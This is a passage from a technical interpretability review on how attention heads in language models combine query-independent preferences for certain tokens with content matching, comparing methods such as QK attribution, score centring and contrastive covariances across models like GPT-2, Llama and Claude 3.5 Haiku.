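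| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.66 | 0.03 |

Park and colleagues treat a negative similarity as the mark of an attention sink. That works for Llama and Gemma 2 but not for Qwen3-4B, which has a similarity of 0.18 yet gives the first token almost the same weight as Gemma2-9B, whose similarity is −0.42. The KeyDiff paper's claim that a favoured key points away from the mean key in decoder models generally therefore looks too broad.

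Cosine similarity is an unreliable measure here because adding the same vector to every key can change it without changing the attention weights. Suppose a sink key is (1, 0) and an ordinary key is (−1, 0), so their similarity is −1. If (0, 3) is added to both, their similarity becomes 0.8. Without RoPE, the difference between the two keys' attention scores stays the same for every query. With RoPE, it stays nearly the same if the shared vector lies in the slowest-rotating dimension pairs.

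Qwen2.5 has a key bias that adds the same vector to every key, which could explain its positive values. GPT-OSS also has a key bias, but it has hardly any sink. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 have no key bias, so any shared component in their keys must come from the average input, as it does for the queries. The averages may also hide differences within a model. In Qwen2.5, the share of heads with a sink changes sharply from one layer to the next, so some layers may resemble Llama.

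A better comparison would use q̄ · (k_1 − k̄), the first token's score minus the average token's score for the mean query. A vector added to every key cancels in this difference, so the result would be comparable between models with and without key biases.

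## Attributing a score to pairs of features

The mean query can show which tokens a head favours, but not which properties of those tokens raise their scores. It also mixes the constant part of the queries with features that are frequent in the sample. QK attribution, which Kamath and colleagues developed at Anthropic, splits a single score into contributions from labelled features and keeps the constant part separate.

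### The terms of the expansion

Kamath and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer. It rewrites the vectors at query token i and key token j as

x_i = Σ_m a_im f_m + b + e_i
x_j = Σ_n a_jn f_n + b + e_j

Here a_im is the activation of feature m at token i, b is a constant vector that the autoencoder learns, and e_i and e_j are the errors. Each vector has three kinds of part, so x_iᵀ W_QK x_j multiplies out into nine kinds of term, which add up exactly to the score (again leaving aside the division by √d). Three of the nine have b on the key side and share the last row of this table:

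| Query side | Key side | Role in the attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| feature | feature | content matching |
| constant | feature | standing preference for a labelled feature |
| constant | error | standing preference for something unlabelled |
| feature | error | matching, unlabelled on the key side |
| error | feature | matching, unlabelled on the query side |
| error | error | matching, unlabelled on both sides |
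| feature, constant or error | constant | none |

The terms in the last row have the same value for every key, so the softmax cancels them, just as it cancels the terms with b_K. A preference for a type of token appears in the second row. For feature n, that term is

a_jn (bᵀ W_QK f_n)

The factor in brackets depends on the head and the autoencoder, not on the text. If f_n marks names and the factor is positive, the head gives names higher scores whatever the query token is. A query bias or the shift of a LayerNorm has the same effect, and Kamath and colleagues include any such shift in the constant, so the term shows that a preference comes from a constant without identifying which one.

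Suppose a head has only two non-negligible interactions. The query feature "Mary" and the key feature "token after Mary" contribute 0.5 times the product of their activations. The constant and the key feature "is a name" contribute 0.4 times the activation of the name feature. If "Mary" has an activation of 3 at the query token, and "Sue" has activations of 2 for "token after Mary" and 4 for "is a name", then "Sue" scores 3 × 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.4 = 4.6. An unrelated name with the same name activation scores 1.6, and "the" scores 0. If the query token is "because", both names score 1.6, which gives each about five times the attention weight of "the".

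The factor bᵀ W_QK f_n can be calculated without running the model on any text, so a researcher could calculate it for every feature and list the ones that a head favours most. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) pass each feature's direction through the next layer's normalisation and key matrix, which measures how the feature changes a token's key. To make the list, a researcher would still need to take the dot product of each result with the constant part of the query.

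Normalisation divides each vector by its own standard deviation or root mean square before a head reads it, so b has a different length at each token and the terms in the last row of the table no longer cancel exactly. The difference is greatest for a token with massive activations, because its large divisor shrinks b almost to zero. Dividing the query-side vector makes the preference stronger for some queries than for others but cannot change which features it favours. With RoPE, the terms in the last row also vary with distance, as the key bias does. Kamath and colleagues describe the method for attention without RoPE and expect it to extend to other common designs.

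### Names

To choose which heads to examine, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much of the connection between a feature at one token and a feature at a later token passes through each head. This amount depends on the head's attention weight and its OV part, so it identifies the heads that matter for one prompt. The researchers do not expect these heads to play the same role in all other texts.

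In the prompt about Aunt Mary Sue, two feature matches help the heads attend to "Sue". A "Mary" feature at the query token interacts with a "token after Mary" feature at the key token, and "name of an aunt or uncle" features at the two tokens interact with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", are weak. If the heads compared only one query direction with one key direction, they could not produce both matches without strong cross terms, so they must make at least two separate comparisons.

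The interaction between the constant and generic name features adds to these matches. It can help narrow the choice to names but cannot pick out "Sue" by itself, because "Mary" is also a name and should gain about as much. Kamath and colleagues mention this interaction as one of several further contributions and do not test whether the answer depends on it.

### Correct answers

The second preference appeared when Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The options were 1776, 1945 and 1865, and the model correctly chose B. Kamath and colleagues found "correct answer" features on the tokens of that option. In the heads that carried the answer forward, these features interacted with both the constant on the query side and query features that signal that a multiple-choice answer is due. The researchers conclude that the heads always favour correct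 answers, and do so more strongly when the model has to give one.

The two contributions add up. For example, if the constant contributed 1 to the correct option's score and the "answer due" features contributed 2, the constant alone would give the option about 2.7 times the weight of an otherwise equal one in any context, and the two together would give it about 20 times the weight when an answer was due.

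A preference of this kind would be hard to find by averaging attention weights over ordinary text, because few tokens there are likely to be answers to a question. QK attribution can find it in a single prompt, but a single prompt is weak evidence that the preference applies "at all times". That conclusion is based on the algebra, in which the constant is present in every query, rather than on tests with many different queries.

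### What steering changes

Kamath and colleagues tested their explanations by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs. For names, they used a simpler prompt in which the correct word after the second "Aunt" is "Sally". They selected between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads and changed the strength of the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only within the QK parts of those heads. When they removed the features, Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". When they also froze the attention weights of all the other heads, they got the same effect by steering fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate for the ones that stop attending to "Sally".

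For the multiple-choice question, they weakened the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. In two other versions of the experiment, they also strengthened those features on the tokens of option A or option C. The model's answer shifted with these changes.

These experiments are good evidence that the features affect where the heads attend. But they alter features and do not isolate the bias term. Changing the activation of key feature n by Δ changes the score by

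Δ q_i · W_K f_n

where q_i is the complete query, with its constant, its features and its error. The same results could occur if the constant contributed nothing and the "answer due" features did all the work.

Steering on the query side would better separate matching from a standing preference, because it changes the matching terms and leaves the constant alone. If the heads still favoured the correct option after an experimenter removed the "answer due" features from the query, a standing preference would be a likely reason, though other query features or the error could also be responsible.

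To test the term's effect directly, an experimenter would run the prompt normally and, for each key, calculate the part of the score that comes from the query-side constant and the chosen key features. They would then subtract only that part from the scores of the selected heads, reapply the softmax and let the model finish its prediction. The queries, the keys and the attention weights of the other heads would keep their original values. A second run could subtract the match with the "answer due" features instead, to show which contribution matters more. Repeating both runs in unrelated contexts would test whether the preference holds regardless of context.

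*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses this kind of subtraction for a different purpose. The researchers inject a vector into a model, which changes both the keys and the query in later heads. They split the resulting change in each attention score into a part due to the keys and a part due to the query. They subtract one part at a time from the scores of selected heads, with everything else fixed, and measure how much the attention weights change. The same procedure would work for the constant's contribution to names or correct answers.

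### Where the preference for correct answers fails

A negative score between a query feature and a key feature can outweigh a head's query-independent preference for certain tokens. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment with 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. Adding a statement that the user would do harm with the answer reduced accuracy to 48.1 per cent. In 93 per cent of cases, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one, so the key-side signal that the heads favour was mostly intact.

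The heads still often attended to the wrong option. The researchers traced this to a query feature for refusing a request and offering an alternative, which interacted negatively with key features for harmful content. The strength of this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features in the same head. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature. Weakening the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent, even when the researchers weakened it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads.

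Lowering both options' scores equally would not change which one the head scored higher, so the harm features must lower the correct option's score more than the wrong one's. Another experiment supports this, as strengthening the harm feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent.

Evidence from other models suggests that "correct answer" features cannot be the whole mechanism. *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* compares prompts that give the question first with prompts that give the options first. When the options come first, the causal mask prevents their tokens from receiving any information about the question, so their vectors generally cannot mark which option is correct. Yet for three pairings of a Llama 3 model with a question type, accuracy was above 90 per cent in both formats, and nearly the same heads contributed most directly to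 the answer.

This doesn't refute the finding in Haiku, because the comparison identifies the heads but not the features behind their scores, and one head can use several interactions at once, as the heads in the Aunt Mary Sue prompt do. But this does mean that a standing preference for correct answers can help only when the question comes before the options.

### What counts as the constant

The division between the constant b and the features depends on how the autoencoder was trained. Suppose a feature f has an activation between 5 and 7 on every token. We could subtract 5 from each activation and add 5f to b without changing any rebuilt vector. If f on the query side raises the scores of names, this effect counts as content matching before the change, but most of it counts as a standing preference after it. A training penalty on the total size of the activations favours the changed version,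 while a limit on the number of active features does little to favour either.

Features active on a large share of tokens are common. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied those active on more than a tenth of all tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. To test whether such features are a by-product of training the autoencoder, they removed the directions these features cover from the model's vectors and trained a new autoencoder on the result. It learned almost no such features, which suggests that they reflect something in the model. For example, some track a token's position in the sentence, paragraph or text, information a model may need everywhere.

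The relation to the mean query shows what the constant leaves out. Ignoring normalisation and b_Q, and writing ā_m for the average activation of feature m and ē for the average error, the mean query gives token j the score

(b + Σ_m ā_m f_m + ē)ᵀ W_QK x_j

*attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* treats the constant b as the average vector in the residual stream, but b is only the first part of that average, so this is exact only if the other two parts are zero or cancel. Activations are never negative, so frequent features usually contribute to the average. A more robust measure of a head's preference for a key feature would combine the constant's contribution with the average contribution of all the query features. This measure would not change if the autoencoder moved 5f from a feature into b.

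Error terms are a separate problem, and they compound because a score multiplies two vectors. If the features and the constant recover 90 per cent of the relevant part of each vector, their product recovers only 81 per cent of the score. Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace how Haiku computes its "correct answer" features because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens. In the experiment with harmful requests, errors also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers had not yet characterised. An error that interacts with the constant is also a standing preference, but nobody can tell what it favours because the error has no label.

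### Heads across the full range of text

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool for checking whether an explanation from one prompt also holds for other texts. The tool displays where a head attends across a large collection of texts, ranks the tokens that receive most of its attention, and runs QK attribution on any pair of tokens.

When they applied this attribution to a head in Haiku that selects answers, none of the examples with the strongest activity were multiple-choice questions. Those examples included a function that classifies sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, a key feature marked some content as relevant, and a query feature indicated that the model was about to produce matching content. The features differed between kinds of text. The key features were nearly at right angles to each other in the residual stream, but the head's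 key projection mapped them close together.

If two features produce nearly the same key, every query gives them similar scores, and so does the constant part of the query. The head's preference for correct answers may therefore be one example of a standing preference for relevant content in general. Measuring the constant's contribution for each of these features would test this. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single function, but they have not surveyed its behaviour systematically and cannot yet describe the function precisely.

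Attribution on individual examples can also miss the limits of a head's behaviour. Another head in Haiku links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". As expected, the attributions pair a feature for "1" with features for the three digits that follow. But when Luger and colleagues tried every year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for the years from 1000 to 1986.

Lists of favoured tokens have a similar weakness. Tests with controlled sentences showed that one head compares cities with countries. The tokens that receive the most attention from this head are mostly places, so from the list alone it seems to favour places regardless of the query.

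### Competition between keys

An attention weight depends on the scores of all the tokens a head can attend to, so even a full explanation of one score does not determine the weight. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by scoring A's keys higher than B's. Suppose that A always scores 10, B always scores 6 and a hundred other tokens score 0. In a text without A, B gets 80 per cent of the weight. If A is present, it gets 98 per cent and B gets 2 per cent. Neither A's score nor B's depends on the query, so the head can follow the rule without content matching.

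The attribution for B would be the same in both texts, so it would not explain why B lost nearly all its weight. Luger and colleagues have so far studied only one pair of tokens at a time, which cannot reveal such rules, and they leave open how often heads use them. Kamath and colleagues calculate attributions, including negative ones, for every key, but someone still has to look through them to find the competition that matters.

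Explaining the difference between the scores of two keys, A and B, in the same row would be an improvement. For each key feature, the calculation would subtract its contribution to B's score from its contribution to A's. Terms that are equal for both keys would cancel, and the remaining terms would explain the ratio of the two attention weights.

### Sparse dictionaries and rules

In *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Wynroe and Sharkey (2024) accounted for competition by training one dictionary for queries and another for keys, mainly to reproduce the attention weights of three layers of GPT-2 small. An autoencoder that reconstructs whole vectors uses part of its capacity on irrelevant detail, because many differences between low scores have no effect after the softmax.

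Each dictionary had 2,400 features. Pairing them across a layer's 12 heads gives about 69 million possible interactions. A second round of training removed those that were unnecessary for the attention weights, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000. This step matters because two features can have a strong interaction in theory but never occur together in a text.

In two layer-10 heads that earlier research had linked to names, the most active pair included a key feature for names. Several query features interacted with that key feature, including one active on titles and another active mainly on prepositions and conjunctions. A head can therefore favour names for many kinds of query without a constant, because different query features produce the same preference in different contexts. Averaging over queries would not distinguish this from a true constant, but subtracting the features one at a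 time would.

Wynroe and Sharkey also found a query feature that was active on a large share of tokens and raised the start-of-text token's scores in several heads. They suggest that biases alone do not explain the attention sink. This fits Ran-Milo and colleagues' finding that much of GPT-2's sink survives without b_Q. Wynroe and Sharkey acknowledge in a footnote that their published formula leaves out the interaction between the query dictionary's constant and the key features, so it does not measure how much of either preference comes from that constant.

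Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, had less success with a stricter dictionary, which pairs each query feature with exactly one key feature. They struggled to match the original attention weights with a reasonable number of active features, and about a thousand features that continue repeated patterns accounted for nearly all of what the dictionary captured. In such a dictionary, a preference for names would need its own query feature, active on every token, and a penalty on active features discourages this.

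*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) turned pairs of features into readable rules for GPT-2 small. One rule predicts that a certain output feature will be active at "then" if "If" came earlier. For most output features, about 100 such rules gave a good description, though they worked less well in higher layers.

Friedman and colleagues' rules also cover how tokens compete for attention. One output feature is active at "com" when "://" came earlier, but less active if the text also contains "twitter", which draws attention away from "://". To test such effects in the first layer, they put one to four copies of a distracting word at the start of a text. The output feature's average activation fell further as they added copies.

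However, every rule needs a query feature, so no rule can describe a head that favours names whatever the query. The formula behind the rules omits the query bias b_Q, any separate constant, and the error. If a head's preference comes from b_Q, the method would have to attribute the effect to particular query features or miss it.

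## Separating preference from matching with averages and contrasts

Researchers can also separate standing preferences from content matching without a dictionary of features, most simply by averaging a head's scores over many queries.

### Centring a table of scores

Take the head from the worked example, which has a query bias of (1, 0), and two queries that score "Mary", "ran" and "the":

| Query | Mary | ran | the | Row average |
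|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Column average | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The column averages are the head's standing preference over these two queries. To find the matching part, subtract the row average and the column average from each score. Both subtractions remove the overall average, so add it back once:

m_ij = s_ij − (row average)_i − (column average)_j + overall average

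This leaves 0.33, −0.67 and 0.33 for the query (1, 0), and −0.33, 0.67 and −0.33 for the query (1, 1). The two queries differ most in their values for "ran".

The column averages are 2, 1 and 0, but the query bias contributes 2, 0 and 0. The extra 1 for "ran" comes from the query (1, 1), whose content matches that word. Centring counts half of this match as a preference. It also gives the query (1, 0) a negative match with "ran", although that query has no content of its own.

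Column averages, like the mean query, depend on the sample. If nine queries in ten were (1, 0), the column average for "ran" would be 0.2. If half were (1, 1) and half (1, −1), it would be 0, and the column averages would equal the contribution of the bias. Column averages therefore help predict what the head does on similar text, but they don't help find the parameter responsible.

The causal mask creates a further problem in GPT-type models, because early tokens are visible to more queries than late ones. Suppose a head gives every visible token a score of 0 for the query at position 2 and a score of 4 for the query at position 3. The head has no preference among the tokens for either query, but the first token's average score is 2 and the third token's is 4, because the third token is visible only to the later query. An experimenter can avoid this error by using only queries that come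 after all the keys being compared.

### Centring vectors instead of scores

In a head without RoPE, we can get the same result by averaging vectors. If k̄ is the mean key, then

m_ij = (q_i − q̄) · (k_j − k̄)

and the preference is q̄ · k_j, as before. This is convenient for large samples, because it needs only two averages and not a table of every query with every key.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses a version with a separate average for each position in the text. Each query and key becomes the average for its position plus a remainder specific to the token, so a score has four parts:

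| Query side | Key side | What the part shows |
|---|---|---|
| average | average | which positions the head favours |
| average | specific | which tokens it favours whatever the query |
| specific | average | usually a nearly equal shift for the whole row |
| specific | specific | content matching |

A preference for names would appear in the second row of this table, but an attention sink on the first token would mostly appear in the first row, because that token's vector hardly varies between texts. Searching only the average–specific part for the tokens a head prefers would therefore miss the sink.

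Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, apply averages to the residual stream itself. They write the vector at position t of text c as

x_ct = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_ct

Here μ is the average over all positions and texts, pos_t is the average at position t minus μ, and ctx_c is the average over text c minus μ. The remainder, resid_ct, includes whatever is particular to one token. Statisticians call this kind of split a two-way analysis of variance.

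Song and Zhong computed these averages from about 6,400 text samples per model. On web text, the position part was 0.84 of the size of the vectors after subtracting μ for GPT-2, compared with 0.14 for Llama 2. We would expect this difference, since GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream and Llama 2 does not. In GPT-2, position averages and text averages were nearly at right angles, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.05.

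They then split each attention score into four parts by separating position from content (everything else) in both the query and the key. They tested this on GPT-2's induction heads, which continue repeated sequences by attending to "B" after "A B … A". The position–position part accounted for these heads' attention to neighbouring tokens, while the content–content part accounted for their attention to an identical token or the token after it. The attention weights alone would not have shown that the heads find "B" by matching tokens rather than by looking back a fixed distance.

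For this split, however, Song and Zhong set μ to zero for convenience. This removes the term that matters most here, μᵀ W_QK x_j, which is a standing preference because it is the same for every query. The term is probably not negligible in GPT-2, where even randomly chosen tokens have similar vectors. Their formula also leaves out b_Q. To find preferences with this method, a researcher would need to keep μ and b_Q on the query side and multiply them by the position and content parts of each key.

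*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) applies a similar analysis of variance to DINOv2, an image model. It reports that content–content interactions make up most of the attention signal, followed by content–position interactions. Most of the signal may still not be content matching, because a fixed preference for certain content also counts as a content–content interaction if the content factor on the query side includes something that all image patches share.

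### Reading preferences from the weights

In the first layer of GPT-2, a researcher can calculate preferences without choosing any queries. Kamoda and colleagues split that layer's attention scores into four matching terms and two preference terms, one for the token's identity and one for its position. To compare the terms' importance, they subtracted one at a time from the scores, reapplied the softmax and measured how much the attention weights changed. Both preference terms mattered, as did the terms that match identity with identity and position with position. The two terms that match an identity with a position mattered less.

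The identity preference tends to favour rare tokens. Its rank correlation with a token's frequency was −0.68 in head 7 and −0.31 in head 1 (counting heads from zero). This resembles the rare-word head that Voita and colleagues found in translation models, but the evidence for a standing preference is more direct here because this term does not include the query token.

Rare tokens also have longer embeddings. *Attention Bias and Positional Encoding (GPT2)*, a web page, derives the same preference term and finds that it correlates positively with embedding length in most first-layer heads, especially heads 7 and 10. But the web page's formula omits LayerNorm, which makes the embeddings almost equally long before they reach the head, so length alone cannot explain the preference in the running model. Kamoda and colleagues included LayerNorm and still found the correlation with frequency, so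 the directions of the embeddings must carry information about how rare the tokens are.

The position preference in heads 1 and 7 rises steadily through the text. Because the mask hides everything after the query, this term makes each query favour the tokens just before it. When an experimenter moves the query one place along, the mask uncovers one more token with a higher value, so the favoured token moves too, even though the preference term for each earlier token stays the same. A preference for a relative position would produce the same shift, so the experimenter can distinguish the two cases only from the scores.

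Kamoda and colleagues also suggest why the first position scores highly in this layer. Its position term would be negative without LayerNorm. But the first position vector has an exceptionally high variance, so LayerNorm divides the term by a large number. This brings the term closer to zero, which makes it high relative to the terms for other positions. In a long text, the rising preference for recent tokens can still outweigh this effect.

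They conclude that their split into preference and matching cannot be made in models without bias terms, such as Llama, but a researcher could use the mean query in place of b_Q. In the first layer, the mean query depends mainly on the average embedding, weighted by token frequency, so it could be estimated from token counts without running the model. Using the mean query would also improve the figures for GPT-2, because the matching terms there still contain whatever the query embeddings have in common.

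### Position and token as separate factors

LayerNorm makes it hard to separate position from identity exactly, because it divides the sum of the two vectors by a number that depends on both. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, approximates this divisor for the first layer of GPT-2. The approximation relies on the token embeddings being nearly at right angles to the position vectors, with cosine similarities below 0.15. Each key then becomes the sum of a position part and a token part. Since the softmax turns sums into products, the attention weight becomes

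a_ij ≈ pos_j · tok_j / Σ_m pos_m · tok_m

The position factors are scaled to add up to one, and Gibson calls them the positional kernel. They are the weights the head would give if every token in the text were the same. For example, if three tokens have position factors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and token factors of 1, 1 and 4, the weights are 0.31, 0.19 and 0.50, so the last token gets the most weight despite having the smallest position factor.

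Gibson tested the approximation on six heads and 100 web texts. It typically put about 5 per cent of the attention weight on the wrong tokens, so it is accurate enough to describe what these heads do on average.

The first-layer kernels have three shapes. Some heads attend to the nearest tokens, some spread their attention with a slow decline over distance, and some attend almost evenly. The shape depends little on the query token and moves with the query's position, so it describes a preference for certain distances rather than for any fixed token.

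The token factors are harder to classify because they also depend on the query token. Gibson put "the" at the query position for most of the analysis, so the factors show which tokens a head favours when the query is "the". Only a comparison with other query tokens can show how much of this preference holds regardless of the query.

Three of the six heads emphasise common function words to varying degrees, so the sum in the denominator depends on how many such words a text contains. Computer programs, which contain unusual numbers of them, produced outlying values in two of these heads. The weight on a favoured word can therefore vary between texts even if the preference stays the same.

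Gibson did not extend the method to RoPE. With rotation, a head might favour one token over another at even positions and do the opposite at odd ones. An average over positions would then show no preference, although the head had a strong one at every position. Preliminary tests on the Pythia models could not rule out this kind of pattern.

### Cities and countries

Averages can also reveal matching that is not visible in a list of favoured tokens, as in the Claude 3.5 Haiku head that seems to favour places. Luger and colleagues tested it with 185 sentences that each list five cities and end by stating that all of them are in a certain country, although only four are. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others.

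To find the cause, they collected the head's query for each country and its key for each city, using short phrases that named them. They then subtracted the average country query from each query and the average city key from each key. A country's centred query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the centred keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, the similarity between a country and its own cities was +0.17, so the head's query and key matrices reverse the sign.

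This is the operation that turns a table of scores into its matching part, except that cosine similarity also divides out the lengths of the vectors. It gives good evidence that the head compares countries with cities. But it cannot show whether the head lowers the scores of a country's own cities or raises those of all the others. Consider two heads:

- One subtracts 1 from a city's score when the query is its own country.
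- The other adds 1 to the city's score when the query is any other country.

The heads have identical centred scores because they differ only in how strongly they favour cities over other words, and centring removes that preference. To measure it, Luger and colleagues would need to include keys for words that are not cities.

Centring also forces the value for foreign cities to be close to zero when there are many countries, which leaves −0.47 as the informative figure. Each city's centred scores must add up to zero over the countries, so if one is far below zero, the rest must average slightly above zero.

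In a second experiment, Luger and colleagues changed the query and kept the keys fixed. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an earlier "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied features for Zambia onto that "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the weight to 0.08. With Lusaka, the Zambian capital, it was 0.10, and the median for 51 other African countries was 0.27. The "a" comes before the replaced word, so its key stayed the same and the large differences must come from the queries. But the gap between 0.87 and 0.27 suggests that the head responds to more than whether two places belong together.

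Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what this head does. Some of the texts that activate it strongly have nothing to do with places, and others mention only places from one region.

### Contrasting matching and non-matching keys

Instead of removing averages, a researcher can compare keys that match a query with keys that don't. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do this with the matrix q kᵀ, which contains the product of every query coordinate with every key coordinate. Its diagonal entries add up to the score. They compute

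ΔC = (average of q kᵀ over matching pairs) − (average of q kᵀ over non-matching pairs)

A singular value decomposition then breaks ΔC into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys. The number of pairs needed to account for 99 per cent of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm is an estimate of how many dimensions the head uses to compare the property. The method needs no trained dictionary, but the researcher has to choose the property in advance.

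#### The toy test

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on a problem whose answer they knew. They trained a single head to find the correct vector among 16 and report its label. Each vector encoded two random properties and one of ten labels, and the query encoded the correct vector's properties in a different way.

To analyse one property, the method compared keys that matched the query on that property with keys that didn't, while keeping the other property the same for both keys. It recovered the right number of dimensions for each property when the head had enough dimensions for both. When the head had too few, it represented the properties in overlapping directions, and the estimates were wrong.

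They also swapped two keys' components along the recovered directions. Swapping the components for both properties moved all the attention from the correct vector to the other one. Swapping components along the same number of random directions moved much less attention.

#### When a standing preference cancels

In language models, ΔC can also contain a standing preference. Write each query as the mean query q̄ plus a deviation δ, and suppose that the matching and non-matching pairs use the same queries. Then

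ΔC = q̄ (k̄⁺ − k̄⁻)ᵀ + (difference between the averages of δ kᵀ)

where k̄⁺ is the average matching key and k̄⁻ the average non-matching key. The term with q̄ contains the standing preference. Unless q̄ is zero, this term vanishes only if the matching and non-matching keys have the same average.

The worked example shows what happens otherwise. Suppose every query is (1, 0), which is just the bias. If we call "Mary" the matching key and "the" the non-matching one, the first entry of ΔC is 2. The method then reports one dimension of matching, even though this head matches nothing because its queries have no content.

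The toy task avoids the problem because its random properties average to zero, which Lee and colleagues explicitly assume in their derivation. But when they plotted Llama's queries and keys for different categories within the directions they had found, the largest component of the variation separated all the queries from all the keys. This could not happen if both groups averaged to zero.

#### Categories

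Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 prompts through Llama 3.1-8B. Each prompt listed items such as fruits, animals and vehicles, then asked for one category. They selected the three heads that best attended to the requested items. For each category, the matching keys were the items in it and the non-matching keys were all the other items.

These two groups have different averages. When the request is for fruit, every matching key is a fruit and no non-matching key is, so a general preference for fruit remains in ΔC. Each of the five categories they examined produced a single dimension, but a fixed query multiplied by the difference between two average keys would also produce one, so the number of dimensions is not evidence for matching.

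The heads clearly match to some extent, since Lee and colleagues chose them for attending to whichever category the prompt requested. Swapping the key parts in the five directions also moved some, but not all, of the attention from items in the requested category to others. It remains unclear how much of each direction reflects a preference.

Combining the categories before taking the difference would remove the preference. Suppose a head adds 2 to the score of every fruit, and 2 to the score of any item in the requested category:

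| Requested category | Average score of matching items | Average score of non-matching items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Any of four others | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The contrast for fruit is 4, and half of it comes from the preference. Averaged over all five categories, the contrast is 2, which is exactly the matching part. Averaging removes the preference because each category supplies the matching keys equally often, so the matching and non-matching keys have the same average preference. To keep a separate result for each category, a researcher could instead subtract the mean query over all five kinds of request before computing ΔC.

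#### Order and identity

In another experiment, each of 3,000 prompts described nine objects in nine labelled boxes, and the model had to name the box that held a given object. The model can find the box by its place in the order or by the object's identity. Lee and colleagues studied nine heads that attended to the right box in at least 30 per cent of cases.

For order, the matching key was the label of the box at the requested object's position, and the non-matching keys were the other boxes' labels. The order of the objects changed from prompt to prompt. If the shuffling is even, each position supplies the matching key equally often, so a general preference for the first box, for example, cancels out.

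But ΔC can still include one preference, because Lee and colleagues asked for the same object in every prompt. If that object was jam, the matching box always contained jam and the other boxes never did. If a label's key encodes what is in its box, the two averages differ, and ΔC includes any preference for the box with jam. Asking for each object equally often would remove this difference. Lee and colleagues did use new objects when they tested the recovered directions by swapping parts of keys, so the effect of those directions probably does not depend only on jam.

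For identity, they compared the box of the object requested in the prompt with the box of a different object requested in a second version of the prompt. A preference for particular objects cancels out in this comparison if each object is equally likely to appear in either role.

The order comparison usually produced two or three dimensions and the identity comparison nine or ten. Swapping the key parts in both sets of directions moved most of the attention to another box, while swapping random directions had almost no effect. Lee and colleagues ran the category and box interventions on both Llama and Qwen3-4B.

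They also used the directions to divide a query into an order part, an identity part and a remainder, and calculated how much each contributed to every token's score. A standing preference can end up in any of these parts. If the mean query lies partly in the order directions, for example, its constant contribution counts as order matching. Subtracting the mean query first and reporting its contribution separately would prevent this.

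### Moving the bias into the token vectors

The query bias complicates all such calculations because a head's score is no longer a single product of two token vectors and a matrix. One solution, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* anticipated, is to add a coordinate that always equals one. Franco and Crovella used this in an earlier method for tracing what causes a head to attend to a token. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, replace it with a shift of the token vectors:

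s_ij = (x_i + c)ᵀ W_QK (x_j + c′)

Here c is the vector described earlier that W_Q turns into b_Q, and c′ is the equivalent vector for the key bias. They calculate c with the pseudoinverse of W_Q, which serves as an inverse for a matrix that is not square. The calculation is reliable if W_Q does not stretch some directions far more than others, and in the heads they checked, the ratio between the largest and smallest stretch was below 1,000.

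In GPT-2, W_Q turns 768 numbers into 64, so many different choices of c give the same b_Q, and the pseudoinverse picks the shortest. All of them produce the same scores, but they differ in how similar they are to a given feature direction. Similarity between c and the feature for "is a name" therefore doesn't show that the head behaves as if every query were a name.

For RoPE, Franco and colleagues also rotate the token vectors before the multiplication, in a way that has the same effect as rotating the queries and keys afterwards. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* explains that this lets a researcher analyse one fixed matrix per head instead of a different one for every distance. Because the token vectors now include the rotation, the preference due to c still changes with distance.

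The shift moves the bias to a convenient place, but this alone does not separate preference from matching, because content that all the queries share still counts as matching.

The tracing method of Franco and colleagues could be adapted to test such a preference. They divide a token's vector into the outputs of earlier parts of the model, and each output into the directions that the head reads. They then remove the contributions that most increase attention to a chosen token, one at a time, until that token's attention weight falls below a threshold. They recalculate the softmax after each removal, so a contribution counts only if it raises the chosen token's score relative to the other tokens' scores. Adding c to the list of contributions would be one way to remove the effect of b_Q from one head at a time, which is the test suggested earlier for GPT-2's attention sink.

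### What each method can mislabel

The methods make different assumptions, so they can disagree about the same head:

| Method | Main assumption | Likely error if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging scores over queries | The sample contains a typical mix of queries | Matching by frequent queries counts as preference |
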